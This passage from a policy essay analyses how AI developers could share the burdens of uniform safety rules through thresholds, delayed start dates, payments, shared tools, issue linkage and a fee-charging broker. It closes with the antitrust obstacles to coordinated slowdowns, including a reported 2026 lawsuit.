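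The effect of a percentage cut also depends on the baseline. Suppose developers A and B each used 60% of their compute for capabilities research last year, but A has since voluntarily reduced its share to 40%. Halving current use would take A to 20% and B to 30%, which would punish A for its restraint. Halving last year's use would take both to 30%. But if developers expect the baseline to be set at a future date, they have a reason to increase their capabilities research before then.

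Parson and Zeckhauser thought countries would accept a crude equal rule more readily when the stakes were low. They doubted it would work for climate change, where some estimates of the cost approached 10% of a country's income. By this reasoning, developers might accept equal rules for outside evaluators but resist an equal limit that could put one of them out of business.

An agreement can also leave out some parties. In Parson and Zeckhauser's example, where ten unequal polluters make equal percentage cuts, a group of nine was stable because the smallest polluter did better outside it. The smallest polluter's absence does little harm, but leaving out a small AI developer could do much more, because a company's size is a poor guide to how dangerous its model is.

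### Thresholds and later start dates

Existing AI laws exempt some developers by setting thresholds for revenue or training compute, but costs can jump when a company crosses one. Lawmakers could make the increase gradual for duties that mainly cost money, such as audits. For example, a developer could pay 2% of its revenue above $500 million, with a maximum payment of $10 million. A company with $501 million in revenue would then owe $20,000 instead of $10 million. But negotiators would have to agree on a starting point, a rate and a maximum.

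This relief is better suited to fixed costs than to precautions that depend on what a model can do. A large developer might also move a risky project into a small affiliate, so the threshold would have to apply to the corporate group as a whole.

The Montreal Protocol let developing countries delay their cuts by ten years if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person each year. They still had to meet the same kind of limit eventually, but substitutes could become cheaper in the meantime.

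Delays are riskier in a fast-moving race. Suppose B is six months behind A, and a rule requires A to pause development for three months before each of its next two releases. If B is exempt from both pauses, it can catch up. A would have good reason to object, especially if B's new model were just as dangerous.

Negotiators could instead start each developer's duties when its models reach a set level of capability. B would have extra time only while its models were below that level. But the developers would need to agree on a measure of capability, and B might hide its progress or avoid the tests that would show it. A fixed date would give B no reason to hide its progress, but B could rush to train a model before that date.

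### When payments separate the rule from power

Developers can also keep a uniform rule and pay those it burdens most. In an earlier example, a payment from A could make B willing to follow a testing rule it would otherwise break. *Coasian Bargaining in World Politics*, by Kennard, Krainin and Ramsay, shows that payments can also change which rule the parties choose.

Suppose A and B are negotiating a waiting period of up to four months. A wait of *x* months gives A a payoff of 10 − *x*² and B a payoff of 8*x* − *x*². Their combined payoff is highest with a two-month wait. A makes a single offer, and B accepts if the offer gives it at least what it could get without an agreement. A would get nothing without an agreement.

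| B's payoff without an agreement | Result without payments | Result with payments |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 month; A gets 9 and B gets 7 | 2 months; B pays A 5, so A gets 11 and B gets 7 |
| 15 | 3 months; A gets 1 and B gets 15 | 2 months; A pays B 3, so A gets 3 and B gets 15 |

Without payments, B gets a longer wait if its outside option is stronger. With payments, the wait is two months either way, and B's outside option affects only who pays whom. The wait would also be two months if B made the offer, but B would keep more of the gain.

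Kennard and colleagues present this as an answer to Krasner's claim that power shapes international rules. It answers only half of his argument, because power still determines who gains. It also requires the strong assumptions that each side knows what the other would get without an agreement, that each can pay as much as necessary, and that an extra unit of money is always worth the same to each.

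Payments can fail when these assumptions do not hold. Suppose A offers B the use of a testing laboratory, which is equally likely to be worth 4 or 10 to B. B always accepts a price of 4 but accepts a price of 10 only half the time. A may still ask for 10, because that yields 5 on average. The two then fail to agree half the time, although both could have gained.

Payments can even make negotiations more likely to break down. If A is unsure of B's outside option and can offer only changes to the rule, it may make a generous concession that gives up little. If A can also demand money, it may ask so much for the concession that B walks away. A may also want a large payment now if it expects B to become stronger and demand better terms later, but B may not have the money yet.

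The two parties may also ignore everyone else. Kennard and colleagues describe how the United States, after losing a trade dispute over its cotton subsidies, settled with Brazil by agreeing to pay $147 million a year to keep them. Two developers could likewise agree on a wait that was best for both of them but too short to protect the public.

### Paying with audits, tools or compute

The countries in the Montreal Protocol created a fund in 1990. Industrial countries pay into it, and it covers the agreed extra costs that developing countries face in complying. China and India, which had stayed out of the original agreement, joined after countries agreed on the fund.

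A similar fund for AI could pay for small developers' audits. If it provided the audits instead of cash, developers would find it harder to spend the money on something else. But the fund would have to work out which costs the rule had caused. Suppose developer A already spends $20 million a year on tests, while developer B spends nothing and needs $20 million to comply. If the fund covers only new costs, B gets $20 million and A gets nothing. A might even have to contribute to the fund after paying for its own tests. This would give other developers a reason to put off safety work until somebody else paid for it.

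Sharing testing tools may be cheaper than paying cash compensation. If A has spent $10 million on a test, it can give B a copy at little extra cost and save B from developing its own. But B could train its model to pass that test without making the model safer. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* notes that some safety measures advance AI capabilities, so sharing them may conflict with limiting the spread of dangerous capabilities. Having an independent tester run the tool would expose less of A's work than giving B a copy.

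Compensation in compute could undo the slowdown it was meant to secure. Suppose B uses 80 chips for capabilities research and 20 for safety, and A lends it 20 more that it may use only for safety. B can then move its own 20 safety chips to capabilities research, which would have 100. A restriction on the borrowed chips works only if auditors check how B uses all its chips.

A might instead give B early access to its best model, so that B could keep serving its customers while delaying its own release. But if B could use the model for research, this too might speed up B's progress. B would also have to trust A not to withdraw access once B had fallen behind.

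### Trading one issue for another

Developers that can't pay each other might trade concessions. Suppose developers A and B disagree about testing and accident reports. On testing, A gets 6 if it has its way and 2 if it gives way, while B gets 3 if it has its way and 2 if it gives way. On reports, A and B swap payoffs. If A gets its way on testing and B on reports, each gets 8 in total. If they toss a coin over each issue, each expects 6.5.

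This works because each developer cares more about a different issue. Each therefore has a reason to pretend to care about both, so that it can demand more in return for a concession. A larger package can also take longer to negotiate, and a dispute over reports could delay an urgent agreement on testing.

All these options have some costs:

| Option | How a developer might exploit it | What could delay agreement | What makes it more complicated |
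|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform rule | Choose a measure that flatters its own models | Those with least to gain insist on a weak rule | Little, apart from the measure itself |
| Size threshold | Move work into a small affiliate | Companies near the line try to move it | Tracking each corporate group |
| Later start date | Rush to train before the date | Rivals dispute who deserves more time | Different duties at different times |
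| Proportional duty | Inflate its baseline or relabel its work | Each developer has its own idea of a fair share | Comparable accounts for every developer |
| Payment or subsidy | Exaggerate its costs | Developers argue over who pays | A fund and someone to check claims |
| Linked issues | Hide which issue it cares about | One dispute blocks the whole package | Several rules to negotiate together |

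Compensation has an advantage over an exemption because the developer still takes the precaution. It therefore seems better suited to a waiting period or a dangerous-capability test, where one exempt developer could defeat the purpose. Graded fees seem good enough for audit costs. A uniform rule without compensation is simplest, and may be enough where every developer clearly gains from it.

### A matchmaker that taxes cooperation

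*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a way to raise money for AI safety research without compulsory taxes. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, and a Pigouvian tax charges people for the harm their actions cause others. A broker would help developers share compute, data and some technical discoveries, and would charge them a fee for each deal to fund the research.

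Suppose two developers could gain 10 in total by sharing resources. Finding a suitable deal and checking compliance themselves would cost them 6, leaving each with 2. If a broker did both for a fee of 4, each would get 3, so they would use the broker.

After the first deal, the developers might bypass the broker and save 2 each in fees. Kapelko answers that the broker would exclude them from future deals. If each expected to gain 3 a year from those deals, they would stay with the broker as long as they valued next year's gains at more than 40% of this year's. But this assumes that excluded developers would lose all the benefits of cooperation. Two companies that already knew and trusted each other might keep cooperating without the broker.

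Sharing resources speeds up the race, so the fee also has to cover the harm from faster AI development, and there is no accepted estimate of that harm. Kapelko proved that, under the model's assumptions, the fund would eventually eliminate the conditions in which developers race even though they expect racing to leave them worse off. But if the fund accounts for most of this effect, doubling the number of deals shortens the time needed by only about 29%.

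The result also depends on what the fund pays for. If too much of the research makes AI more capable as well as safer, arranging more deals doesn't help, and may make things worse. Kapelko therefore wants the fund to measure how closely each project is tied to general capabilities and reject those above a limit.

The model splits the gain equally between the two partners and omits differences in the cost of complying with a safety rule. The proposal could therefore fund safety research, but it does not yet compensate the developers that a uniform rule would burden most. It also does not examine whether competition law would allow the deals.

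### What competition law allows

Competition law (antitrust law in the US) restricts agreements between rivals even when they say their purpose is good. In 1978, for example, the US Supreme Court refused to let a society of engineers defend its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that the ban protected public safety.

In September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow down. The plaintiffs say the slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Huamani, 2026). They do not object to a company slowing down by itself. Their evidence includes favourable public replies from the other companies' leaders to Amodei's first essay on the day it appeared.

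Amodei had written that coordinating the pace of development would need a government waiver, while Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that both statements are now part of a case under the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrain trade. The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies made an agreement, not merely that they expressed similar opinions.

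Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. In business slang, a moat is a barrier that protects a company from competitors, so the administration's objection is about who would benefit. A broad exemption would make that objection hard to answer, because companies could use the exemption for a waiting period that protected the public or for one that mainly kept newcomers out.

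Companies may be able to cooperate more narrowly. *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked contributors whether existing law can distinguish genuine, narrowly tailored safety cooperation from other agreements, or whether such cooperation needs special protection. Sharing a test for dangerous behaviour would probably be easier to defend under antitrust law than agreeing on release dates, because each company could still decide when to release its model.

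Compensation makes the legal problem harder. If A paid B to release a model later, the deal would look much like a company paying a competitor to stay out of its market, even if both wanted more time for tests. A government could avoid much of this legal risk by setting the waiting period itself, collecting a levy from developers and using it to pay for audits, but passing such a law would take time. If developers were permitted only to coordinate a uniform wait, they would still not be allowed to make the payments that might persuade the most heavily burdened developer to keep to it.
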